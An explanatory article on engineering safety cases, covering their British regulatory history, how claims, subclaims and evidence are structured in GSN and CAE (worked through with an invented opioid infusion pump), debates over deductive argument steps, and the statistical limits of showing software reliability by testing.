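# Safety cases and assurance cases: structure, evidence and use by regulators

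## What a safety case is and where the idea came from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the case, and someone independent, often a government regulator, then examines it for faults. British nuclear operators, offshore oil companies and defence contractors have to produce safety cases. Engineers use the wider term assurance case for the same kind of argument about any important property, such as security or reliability.

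A safety case is usually defined as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given ...". This wording comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007). Newer issues of the standard have replaced the 2007 one, but the Ministry's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), keeps the definition.

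### The definition, part by part

Suppose the owner of a block of flats wants to argue that its passenger lift is acceptably safe for carrying residents. That is a claim, a statement that is either true or false. Nobody can check it directly, so the owner supports it with more specific statements, or subclaims: the car cannot fall, the doors cannot open onto an empty shaft, and a trapped passenger can call for help and get out. The reasoning that connects the subclaims to the main claim is an argument step. Here, the reasoning is that the subclaims cover every serious way the lift could hurt someone. A reviewer can challenge this even if each subclaim is true, for instance by pointing out that none of them covers a fire in the shaft. An argument is "structured" when its author sets out the claims, subclaims and steps so that a reader can find and test each one. Engineers often draw these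 arguments as diagrams, in notations such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

Every line of argument has to end in evidence. For the lift, this might be brake tests, a stress calculation for the cables, fault records from other lifts of the same model and the opinion of an experienced engineer. The Ministry of Defence asks its contractors for diverse evidence, so that a mistake in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. It also asks for more and better evidence where the system is riskier, more complex or less familiar.

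A safety case covers a given application in a given environment. For a passenger lift, the application is carrying people up to a certain weight, so the case does not cover filling the car with bricks. The environment is a dry indoor shaft with regular maintenance. The same lift on a ship would need a new argument about salt, vibration and rolling. The Ministry of Defence counts people and procedures as parts of a system, along with the equipment, so the argument should also cover the maintenance crew and its instructions.

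A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as landing doors standing open with no car behind them. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. No lift has zero risk, so a standard is needed for how much is acceptable. In Britain, risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The lift's owner must therefore fit a second door sensor if it is cheap and prevents falls, but need not rebuild the shaft to remove a tiny remaining risk. Some risks are too high to accept on this test alone, and the Ministry tolerates them only in exceptional circumstances. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product or operation meets its safety requirements, as when an inspector certifies the lift.

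### What a safety case is not

A hazard analysis describes what could go wrong with a system and by what sequence of events. A safety case needs this analysis, but identifying hazards is not enough to show that the system is safe. The case also needs an argument that the controls are good enough and that the analysts looked hard enough for hazards.

A compliance checklist records which clauses of a standard the developer has met. The Ministry of Defence wants a checklist as well as a safety case, but the checklist gives no reason to think that meeting the clauses makes this particular system safe. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, regards a safety case's explicit argument as the main novelty of the approach. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), he writes that conventional guidelines essentially specify only the evidence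 to produce. Their drafters presumably had reasons for choosing that evidence, but the guidelines do not state them, which makes it hard to judge whether those reasons still hold for a new kind of system.

The safety case report summarizes the case at one moment, for people who have to make a decision. The case itself grows from the system's first concept to its disposal, and its evidence need not sit in one place. According to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by a safety regulator who had worked on the British offshore regime, the case for some older nuclear installations ran to thousands of separate documents. People use the term "safety case" loosely. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, applies it both to all the documentation and to whatever subset an operator submits, so someone who has "read the safety case" may well have read only the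 report.

### Prescriptive and goal-based regulation

Safety cases belong to goal-based regulation, in which the rules state the safety outcome and leave the developer to show how it is met. Under prescriptive regulation, the rules specify which design features or work processes the developer must use. Wilkinson gives a British example of each. The Factories Act of 1961 required that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the factory owner to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it.

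Critics of prescriptive regulation sometimes underrate its record. Nineteenth-century steam boilers were prone to explode, and engineers responded by investigating failures, writing codes and setting up inspections. Rushby cites British figures showing that explosions fell from 561 in the decade from 1866 to 317 in the decade from 1886, and deaths from 636 to 185, even though boiler pressures had risen considerably. An 1899 assessment attributed the improvement to better design, operation and technology, such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them.

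The weakness of such rules is that they are based on past experience. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam, a good rule that came only after the deaths. For a plant unlike any before it, there may be no accident to learn from, and a rule written for older technology can also hinder a safer design. Goal-based regulation lets the developer deal with both problems, but somebody then has to show that the goal has been met, and they do this with a safety case.

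Few regimes are purely prescriptive or purely goal-setting. The engineer Nancy Leveson points out that a legal duty to write a safety case is itself a prescriptive rule. In a later review of Leveson's *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson replies that this is true only in a narrow, academic sense, because the operator chooses the arguments inside the case. Wilkinson is right about the contents, but the operator is in effect writing rules for itself, because once the regulator accepts an offshore case, operating the installation in any other way is an offence.

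There are also practical reasons to mix goals with prescriptive rules. When a hazard and its remedy are well known, making each company argue the point afresh wastes effort and invites bad arguments. Goals can also be hard to interpret. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and found that the move towards goals had at times caused confusion, notably over what "reasonably practicable" meant, and that companies needed detailed guidance from the regulator. Defence Standard 00-56 uses both styles, defining a system as "safe" only if its risks are ALARP and it meets any prescriptive requirements that apply to it.

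### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

The safety case developed in Britain, largely in response to accidents. On 10 October 1957 a fire took hold in the core of a reactor at Windscale, in northwest England, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority made plutonium for defence. The fire released significant quantities of radioactive material over two days. A committee of inquiry under Sir William Penney started work within a week and interviewed 37 people, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

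The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a new inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The law at first excluded Windscale itself and the Authority's other sites, and the inspectors spent the 1960s on civil power stations. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the earlier law. It requires operators to hold a licence, and a standard licence condition now requires an adequate safety case. The fire thus led to the safety case through licensing, which required an operator to satisfy an inspector before starting up. In the early 1970s the inspectorate stopped construction of the reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the design of the boilers, and the redesign took nearly 18 months. The electricity board wanted to hear objections sooner to avoid more such surprises, which led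 to a preliminary safety report before construction.

The chemical industry arrived at something similar in a different way. In 1972 a planned review of workplace safety under Lord Robens concluded that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them. Then in 1974 several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped from a plant at Flixborough after a badly executed change to the process. The explosion killed 28 people and injured 36 on the site, with another 53 recorded casualties beyond it. In 1976 an expert committee proposed that operators of dangerous plants should identify themselves to the authorities, assess and control their hazards, and prepare to limit the damage if control failed. A toxic release at Seveso in Italy that year was followed by a European directive that drew a good deal on the British ideas. From 1984 British manufacturers had to write a safety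 report covering their dangerous substances, their management, possible major accidents and the measures against them. Wilkinson treats these reports as safety cases under another name and calls the approach radical for its time, because manufacturers now had to assess their own sites.

None of this reached the offshore oil industry. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of the Piper Alpha platform, in the North Sea, started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The government asked Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry, and John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented its findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The inquiry found that the underlying causes were failures of communication and weaknesses in management control. Senior managers at Occidental, the operator, had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and the crew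 lacked adequate training for a major emergency. Fewer of the men in the accommodation block might have died if someone had told them to get out by whatever means they could.

The inquiry's findings about the regulator explain its remedy. The Department of Energy had regularly inspected Piper Alpha and found deficiencies, and the courts had convicted Occidental over some of them. But the system put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed safety, and an inspector can find individual defects without noticing that nobody is managing safety as a whole. The department also had few inspectors. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, put the number at eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Cullen also objected to the rules themselves. Vielvoye (1990) reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that many of them imposed solutions instead of setting objectives, some were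 out of date, and complying with them could take the place of wider thinking about safety.

Cullen therefore recommended that each operator assess its own installation and present the results as a safety case. The case would have to cover the company's safety management system, the control of major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew, and the means of evacuation, escape and rescue. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. New regulations would mostly set goals but keep some detailed rules. The government accepted these recommendations, moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and made regulations that came into force on 31 May 1993, as the HSE recounts in its evaluation of them.

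Disasters helped spread the idea, but Sujan and colleagues found that economic, organisational and technological change also mattered in every industry they looked at. The Ministry of Defence, for example, made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996 without having had a disaster like Piper Alpha. Sujan and colleagues also note that Cullen's report intended the safety case mainly for the operator, to assure itself that it had gone about safety systematically, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. Later practice has often lost sight of this. Nearly four decades after Piper Alpha, British nuclear regulators are still trying to restore the original purpose. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), new guidance should help operators return their cases to being practical documents for running a plant, "rather than documents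 produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process".

### Sound, accepted, safe

"The lift's safety argument is sound", "the inspector has accepted the lift's safety case" and "the lift is safe" are three different statements. Any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

A safety argument is sound if its evidence is genuine and gives strong grounds for the claim. In pure logic, a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, but safety arguments are rarely that certain because nobody can list every circumstance in which a system will operate. Rushby accepts that assurance can give no absolute guarantee. An owner might argue carefully from good tests and still be wrong because the cable has a flaw that no available test could find.

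The people who decide whether to accept a safety case have limited time and work mostly from documents. Wilkinson reports seeing well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases made conditions look better than they were. In Wilkinson's experience, accidents usually happen because operators fail to meet the standards they set themselves in the case. This is one regulator's impression, not a count, but care over the document would not catch such a failure, because the argument may be sound even when the real plant does not match the one it describes. Sometimes the document itself is the problem, as with the seriously flawed safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan.

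Safety is a property of the lift itself, which can run harmlessly for forty years with no written argument. Defence Standard 00-56 blurs this slightly by calling a system safe only when someone has demonstrated that the risk is low enough. That makes sense in a contract, where the buyer is paying for the demonstration as well as the equipment, but it makes the machine's safety depend partly on the quality of the argument. Elsewhere the standard keeps the two separate. Contractors must keep collecting data from the system in use, and if the data refute the safety case, they must make the system safe and then correct the case.

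## How a safety argument is built from claims, subclaims and evidence

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. On a hospital ward, the drug is often an opioid such as morphine, which relieves pain but also slows breathing, so an overdose can kill. The pump in this section is invented, but several of its details come from Weinstock and Goodenough's *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (2009), which works through part of the argument for a similar imaginary pump.

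### An argument for a hospital pump

The argument starts with the claim that the pump is acceptably safe for giving opioids to adults on a surgical ward. Before supporting this claim, the maker must define its terms and scope. Here, the pump runs continuously at the rate the nurse programs, the patient has no button to request more, and "acceptably safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The maker also assumes that the doctor prescribed a suitable drug and dose, because the pump cannot detect a wrong prescription.

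The maker can then divide the claim by listing safety requirements and showing that the pump meets each one, but may lose sight of why the requirements exist. Weinstock and Goodenough give the example of an alarm that must sound between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Tests can confirm that it does without showing whether ten minutes is long enough for a busy nurse to arrive, or whether anyone can hear the alarm. If the maker starts from the hazard, which is that a patient's drug stops because the battery died, those questions become part of the argument.

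One hazard is over-delivery, which has three causes in this example. In free flow, the tube comes loose from the pump and gravity empties the bag into the patient. In a keying error, the nurse types 10 millilitres an hour instead of 1.0. In a software fault, the nurse enters the right rate and the pump delivers a higher one. The maker has a defence against each: a clamp that shuts when the tube leaves the pump, a library of dose limits that triggers a warning, and a separate circuit that stops the motor if the flow gets too high.

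- Claim: The pump is acceptably safe for giving opioids to adults on a surgical ward.
  - Context: continuous infusion at a rate the nurse programs; no patient button; "acceptably safe" means that the risk from every hazard is ALARP.
  - Assumption: the doctor has prescribed a suitable drug and dose.
  - Argument step: consider each hazard in turn.
  - Subclaim: The risk from under-delivery is ALARP. (Not developed here.)
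  - Subclaim: The risk from air in the tube is ALARP. (Not developed here.)
  - Subclaim: The pump has no other serious hazard. (Not developed here.)
  - Subclaim: The risk from over-delivery is ALARP.
    - Argument step: consider each cause of over-delivery in turn.
    - Subclaim: The risk from free flow is ALARP.
      - Evidence: bench tests in which technicians pulled the tube out of running pumps and measured the flow.
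    - Subclaim: The risk from keying errors is ALARP.
      - Evidence: trials in which ward nurses programmed the pump; tests of the dose-limit warnings.
    - Subclaim: The risk from software faults is ALARP.
      - Evidence: analysis of the code; bench tests of the software; bench tests of the cut-off circuit.
    - Subclaim: Over-delivery has no other credible cause.
      - Evidence: the record of the hazard analysis; incident reports from similar pumps.

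A full case would also record which further protections the maker rejected for each cause, and why, because a low risk is not necessarily as low as practicable.

The maker has roughly followed a method that Tim Kelly set out in his 1998 doctoral thesis at the University of York. Under this method, the maker states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a way to support it, defines the terms used in that approach, and writes the subclaims. The maker then repeats these steps for each subclaim until evidence can support it directly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) still treats this method as the best established way to begin.

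### Why the list of causes has to be complete

The last subclaim under over-delivery is easy to leave out because it is about the list of causes rather than any part of the pump. Without it, the argument would be that the risk from over-delivery is ALARP because the risks from free flow, keying errors and software faults are each ALARP.

The same argument could be made for a second pump, identical except that the patient can press a button for an extra dose and the designers forgot to limit how often. The clamp works, the nurses type correctly, and the software does what its specification requires, since nobody specified a limit. All three subclaims are true, yet a patient who keeps pressing the button can still overdose and stop breathing. The three subclaims are therefore not enough to establish the claim above them for either pump, even if the first pump's risk from over-delivery is in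 fact ALARP.

With the deleted claim restored, a reviewer has a specific statement to challenge, and the maker knows what to revisit if a later model has a patient button, as many real opioid pumps do. Restoring the claim does not make the list complete.

The same gap can occur one level up, where the argument is split by hazard. Weinstock and Goodenough divide their top claim over "all known hazards" and name a few in a note. They acknowledge that there could be others, such as a top-heavy stand falling on the patient, but leave these out because they develop only the part of the argument about programming the pump. That is reasonable in an illustration, but a finished case would need the missing claim.

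### Goal Structuring Notation

An indented list becomes hard to follow once it has hundreds of entries, which is why engineers prefer diagrams. The commonest notation is GSN, which researchers at York devised in the early 1990s. Its rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the SCSC being the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association. GSN has six main elements:

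- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, states a claim, such as "The risk from free flow is ALARP".
- A strategy, a parallelogram, describes how subclaims support the claim above them. "Consider each cause of over-delivery in turn" is a strategy.
- A solution, a circle, refers to an item of evidence, such as the report on the clamp tests.
- Context, a box with rounded ends, explains what the words of a claim cover. The definition of "acceptably safe" would go here.
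- An assumption, an oval marked A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, like the one about the doctor's prescription.
- A justification, an oval marked J, gives the author's reason for a claim or strategy. The maker might explain that hospitals already sort over-delivery incidents by cause.

Solid-headed arrows lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to context, assumptions and justifications. Context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where the author attaches them, but a justification applies only to its own element. A small diamond under a goal means the author has not developed it, so the pump's under-delivery goal would have one. No goal may support itself, even indirectly.

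An author can state as an assumption that a list is complete. In one of the standard's own illustrations, the strategy is to eliminate all hazards, and the attached assumption is that "All credible hazards have been identified". The assumption is stated openly, but no evidence supports it, even though the whole split depends on it. The notation doesn't require this. In the mapping that SCSC publishes between GSN and a common format for exchanging assurance cases, an assumption is a claim labelled "assumed", so an author can turn it into a goal and supply evidence, as the pump's maker does.

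Rushby also objects that GSN lets authors omit the strategy between a goal and its subgoals when they think it obvious, so two readers may supply different ones. He adds that engineers disagree about whether a context box defines terms or makes a further claim about the system, which would need support.

Rushby is more concerned about a longer sample argument from the standard. Its top goal, that a control system is acceptably safe, splits into one goal about hazards and another about how carefully the developers wrote the software. The argument doesn't connect these two goals, so a reader cannot tell which hazards the software causes or prevents. Rushby's revision covers the software under each hazard whose probability it affects. For the same reason, the pump's software faults appear under over-delivery rather than in a separate branch.

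### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

The London firm Adelard developed the other main notation, CAE. It has fewer shapes and emphasizes the reasoning more. An argument node always links a claim to its subclaims and gives the reason the subclaims are enough. A side claim gives the conditions under which that reasoning works. In the pump's argument, the side claim for the split by cause is "Over-delivery has no other credible cause."

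Adelard found that engineers use the same few kinds of step again and again, and turned them into standard building blocks. Rushby describes five:

- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, for instance by component, operating mode, environment or stage of life. The pump's split by cause is a decomposition. The side claim has to say why the parts add up, and sometimes they do not: an aeroplane is not safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe.
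- Substitution carries a claim over from one thing to an equivalent one. The maker tests twenty pumps and draws a conclusion about every pump from the same production line, or relies on the record of an earlier model. The side claim is that the two are alike in the ways that matter.
- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, as when the maker turns "acceptably safe" into "the risk from every hazard is ALARP".
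- Calculation derives a claim from others by arithmetic or formal proof. If the second pump gave 1 milligram at each press and then ignored the button for six minutes, the patient could get at most ten extra doses, or 10 milligrams, in an hour.
- Evidence incorporation joins a claim at the bottom of the argument to the evidence for it, such as the free-flow claim to the clamp tests.

Rushby was surprised that Adelard's decompositions did not include a split by hazard, since this is one of the most common ways to organise a safety case. The blocks are still useful because an author who has to name the kind of step also has to look up its side claim. Doing so would have revealed the pump's missing cause.

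### Toulmin's model of argument

Both notations descend from the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, as Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra explain in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. In the 1950s, Toulmin objected that formal logic deals with certainties, whereas lawyers, scientists and everyone else mostly argue with words like "probably" and "unless". His alternative has six elements. Suppose that the pump's clamp closed in all 500 bench tests.

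- The claim is that the clamp will prevent free flow on the ward.
- The grounds are the 500 successful tests.
- The warrant is the general rule that leads from the grounds to the claim: a clamp that closes reliably on the bench will close on a ward.
- The backing is the reason to trust that rule, such as ten years of records for the same clamp in other pumps.
- The qualifier says how strong the conclusion is: "almost certainly".
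- The rebuttal gives the exceptions: unless a nurse fits another company's tubing.

Toulmin described single steps. Later writers chained them together, so that the claim of one step became the grounds of the next, and this produced the layered structure of a safety case. The pump's argument maps onto all three schemes, though not perfectly:

| Part of the pump's argument | GSN | CAE | Toulmin |
|---|---|---|---|
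| The risk from over-delivery is ALARP | Goal | Claim | Claim |
| Consider each cause in turn | Strategy | Argument (decomposition) | Warrant |
| Results of the clamp tests | Solution | Evidence | Grounds |
| Why a split by cause is sensible | Justification | Part of the argument | Backing |
| Over-delivery has no other credible cause | Goal | Side claim | Rebuttal, turned round ("unless there is another cause") |
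| Adults, surgical ward, no patient button | Context | System information | No direct counterpart |

The qualifier is missing from the table because neither notation has an element for it. Rushby thinks authors should restore it in any argument that falls short of proof. Without it, the claim at the top of the diagram is stated without qualification even when a claim at the bottom is only "almost certainly" true.

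It is unclear whether Toulmin's scheme helps people to judge arguments. Rushby cites an experiment by Adelman and colleagues in which people used the scheme to assess the arguments in two invented magazine articles, with inconclusive results. Magazine articles are very different from safety cases, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

### Should the steps be deductive?

A step in the argument is deductive if the subclaims guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they only make it likely. The lowest steps, from evidence to claims, have to be inductive, because 500 successful tests cannot guarantee that the next one will succeed. It is disputed whether the higher steps, from claims to other claims, should be deductive. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, argues that they all should be by the time the case is finished.

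If subclaims only suggest the claim above them, some further statement would presumably close the gap. If nobody can imagine such a statement, the step is a fallacy. If the maker knows the missing statement, it belongs in the argument, where someone has to support it. Otherwise, nobody can say how large the gap is. Safety case writers often respond by adding reassuring claims about staff training or careful procedures, but there is no way to tell when they have added enough.

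By contrast, a reviewer can check a deductive step by asking whether all its subclaims could be true and the claim still false. Reviewers can do this one step at a time, which matters when a case is too large for anyone to hold in mind. The only remaining doubt is then about the evidence, which people have methods for weighing.

Hawkins, who works at York, belongs to the other tradition and regards safety arguments as mostly inductive. The best reason for this view is that a list of exceptions is never complete. Philosophers of science have the same problem with physical laws. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless something rigid encases it, someone is hammering one end flat, and so on. The claim "Over-delivery has no other credible cause" makes the pump's step look deductive by ruling out every unknown exception at once. The evidence for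 that claim is that people searched for other causes and found none, which gives it only limited support.

Rushby does not expect certainty either. He replies that nobody can act on a statement that the steps are inductive, whereas reviewers can challenge a flat statement that the list is complete by looking for an exception.

Hawkins and Rushby ask for much the same evidence in practice, but they disagree about where it belongs in the argument. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump whose listed hazards are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A challenger objects that the list may be incomplete, and experience with earlier pumps shows that it is, because some patients had allergic reactions to the materials. Hawkins adds the missing hazard and two supporting arguments. A "confidence argument" covers how well the team searched for hazards, and an "operational argument"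 covers how users will report new ones. Hawkins keeps these separate so that the main argument stays short and focused on risk. Rushby thinks separating them is a mistake and wants the completeness of the hazard list to be an ordinary subclaim in the main argument.

Deductive steps are also harder to write than they look. Even a complete list of causes does not make the pump's split by cause deductive, because one measure can protect against several causes. Suppose a monitor that sounds an alarm when the patient's breathing slows would protect against all three causes of over-delivery: free flow, keying errors and software faults. Its cost might be grossly disproportionate to the benefit against any one cause, but not to the benefit against all three. Without the monitor, every subclaim would then be true, but the risk from over-delivery would not be ALARP. The maker therefore has to add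 a claim that no practicable measure against several causes at once remains. The example supports Rushby, because only the demand for a deductive step exposes the gap, but it also supports Hawkins, because there is no reason to think that no other gaps remain.

Two papers take positions between requiring deductive steps and allowing inductive ones. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts inductive steps while a system is under development but wants them to be deductive eventually. It suggests that software tools could attach a dummy side claim to each unfinished step to mark that something is missing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is more permissive. It counts a case as logically sound if its deductive steps are valid and its inductive steps pass a threshold of probability or credibility fixed beforehand. This is closer to how engineers argue, but it does not answer Rushby's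 objection, because somebody still has to judge the size of an unknown gap against the threshold. A sensible course for the pump's maker is to write each step as if it were deductive, look hard for counterexamples, and plan for having missed some.

### Reusable patterns and modular cases

Makers of similar products need similar arguments, so Kelly's thesis also collected patterns, which are arguments with blanks to fill in. The claim "The risk from {hazard} is ALARP" might appear once for each hazard, and GSN has symbols for repeated, optional and alternative branches. SCSC wants each pattern to come with a description of its purpose, when it applies, what work remains after the blanks are filled in, and how people commonly misuse it. A good pattern for splitting a claim by hazard would include the claim that the list of hazards is complete, so that authors don't forget it.

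Weinstock and Goodenough build a pattern from advice by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on testing how people use a device. In the pump's keying trials, the nurses might be biased because the maker is paying for the study. They might also be more capable, more motivated or more recently trained than nurses in general. The staff recording the results might help the nurses without meaning to. The pattern has a subclaim to rule out each of these problems.

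Weinstock and Goodenough expect patterns to save reviewers time. If a pattern has succeeded before, the reviewer need only check that its assumptions still hold and that the new evidence fits, without repeating the reasoning. Skipping that step is also risky, because the old reasoning may not suit the new device. Rushby points out that an author can state the conditions for a single step quite precisely in a side claim, but that this is much harder for a template covering a whole argument. One proposal is to give each template a list of critical questions for the author to answer before using it.

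Engineers use argument patterns in practice. Adelard wrote templates for safety cases on British military weapons and explosives, and researchers developed five patterns for software safety and evaluated them on two case studies. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes reusable templates, called "theories", as a basic element of the newest version of CAE. But two case studies are too few to show whether patterns reduce mistakes in arguments, and the time savings that Weinstock and Goodenough describe were a forecast.

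Large cases have many authors, who need to work on separate parts. In GSN they can divide the argument into modules. If the pump's maker buys its software, the supplier might write a module that supports the claim "The motor never runs faster than the programmed rate". The maker then cites this claim as an "away goal", a goal supported in another module. Bishop and colleagues say that the supplier should show that the component meets its specification. The supplier cannot sensibly claim that the software is safe, because safety depends on what the software is connected to. The buyer also needs to know that the component suits the application and will not interfere with other components.

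Modular arguments tend to fail when the modules assume different contexts. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 defines an inference as a step from subclaims to a claim "under a specified context", according to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024). If the software supplier tested with one motor and the pump's maker fitted another, the supplier's claim is true but does not apply to the pump. Under SCSC's rules, an author who cites an away goal asserts that the two contexts are consistent. Rushby objected in 2015 that no tool checked this, so it depended on people reading both modules carefully.

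### Branches that share evidence

A single claim or piece of evidence can support several claims in these diagrams, even though engineers call them trees. In Weinstock and Goodenough's argument, a claim about mistakes in units, such as millilitres for microlitres, supports both the claim that the nurse entered what they meant to enter and the claim that the entry matches the prescription. One set of keypad, hardware and software tests also serves as evidence in more than one place. Reusing evidence this way is fine, but it becomes misleading when two lines of support that share it look like backups for each other.

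The pump's maker supports the claim about software faults with bench tests of the software and of the cut-off circuit. Suppose each set of tests has a one in ten chance of passing a pump that should fail. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sets are wrong about such a pump is one in a hundred. But the technicians used the same flow meter for both. If it reads low, both sets will pass a pump that delivers too much, and if the meter is the main source of error, the chance that both are wrong is close to one in ten.

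Rushby recommends separate subclaims only for independent evidence. Items that depend on each other should go together under one claim, where a reviewer can weigh them jointly. The software and cut-off tests are already together in the pump's argument, but the clamp tests, which used the same meter, are in the free-flow branch. The diagram will not show this shared dependence unless the maker adds a claim that the meter was accurate and links all three sets of tests to it. Even tests and a mathematical proof of the code, which seem quite different, can both be wrong if they start from the same mistaken specification.

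## What evidence can show, and the limits of testing

Evidence directly shows something narrower than the claim it supports. Bench tests of an infusion pump, for example, show that particular pumps delivered the right dose on particular days. To conclude anything about patients on a ward, the maker also has to assume that the flow meter was accurate, that the test settings resembled real use, and that the pumps on sale are like the ones tested.

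| Evidence | What it shows directly | What the maker has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A team searched for hazards by a stated method and found these | The search was good enough to find every serious hazard |
| Tests | These pumps worked on these inputs | The inputs resemble real use, and the testers would have noticed a failure |
| Formal proof | Every run of a mathematical model has a stated property | The model matches the real pump, and safety depends on that property |
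| Process records | The staff did the work that the plan called for | Such work usually produces safe pumps, and this pump is no exception |
| Operating history | Earlier pumps ran for so many hours with so many reported incidents | Nurses report incidents, and the new pump and its setting are like the old ones |
| Expert judgement | A named engineer holds this opinion | The engineer is usually right about such things |

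Expert judgement has its own row, but somebody also has to use it to decide whether the assumptions in the right-hand column hold.

### Product and process

Tests, proofs and operating histories are evidence about the product, while training certificates and review minutes are evidence about how people made it. A hazard analysis provides both kinds of evidence, since it lists the product's hazards and records how the team looked for them.

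Evidence about how a product was developed supports a safety claim only if that way of working generally produces safe products. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how strong that general claim could be. Suppose a company has used one method on n products, and all of them met their reliability target. If an assessor began with no opinion about the method, a standard rule of probability puts the chance that the next product also meets its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a one in seven chance of missing its target.

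Even that is probably generous, because it treats all the products as alike. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, which carries the pilot's commands electronically. Nobody has a measure of similarity that would answer this. Companies also seldom know whether their earlier products met an extreme target or just haven't failed yet.

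Operating history is evidence about a product, but often about an older version or a different setting. People seeking approval for critical systems use phrases such as "proven-in-use" for arguments from operating history (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*). A good record can also end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept downtime within three minutes a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

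### How long failure-free testing takes

Suppose that a piece of software fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If a test of T hours ends with no failures, high values of λ become hard to believe, and statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would have caused a failure at least 95% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which

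e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

The same rule applies to separate trials. The pump's clamp closed in all 500 bench tests, so the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing on each use is about 3/500, or one in 167. This is weak evidence for a part that may have to work thousands of times a year across a hospital.

American guidance on airliners sets the best-known target for extreme reliability, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, not counting software faults. Testing would have to run for three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, to show this. The target is still defensible for a large fleet. At that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at about one in ten, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

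Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the time to 34 years, but few makers of expensive equipment can do that. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/T. If the engineers then correct the fault, they may introduce a worse one, so they need another long failure-free run to be confident in the new version.

A 95% bound is also easy to misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is lower. To get that probability, the assessor needs a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an assessor with no initial opinion, T failure-free hours give even odds that the software will run for another T hours without failing. An even chance of a billion further failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years, even though this is a weaker claim than the 95% bound.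 In another of their examples, an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but tests for only a thousand must essentially believe the claim before the test begins.

Mechanical engineers can often test under extra stress instead of testing every condition, because a lift cable that holds ten tonnes will also hold one. Software lacks this continuity, so a software-controlled pump that works correctly at 10.0 and 10.2 millilitres an hour may still fail at 10.1.

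### Attempts to get round the limit

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, examines several ways of shortening the test. Its target is a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, about ten times as strict as one failure in a billion hours.

One approach is to record the failures that engineers find and fix during testing, and extrapolate the improvement. But faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the faults that remain cause failures only rarely. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler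 and Finelli fitted a simple reliability growth model to six experimental programs and extrapolated to the point where each would meet their target. By this estimate, finding the last bug necessary to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

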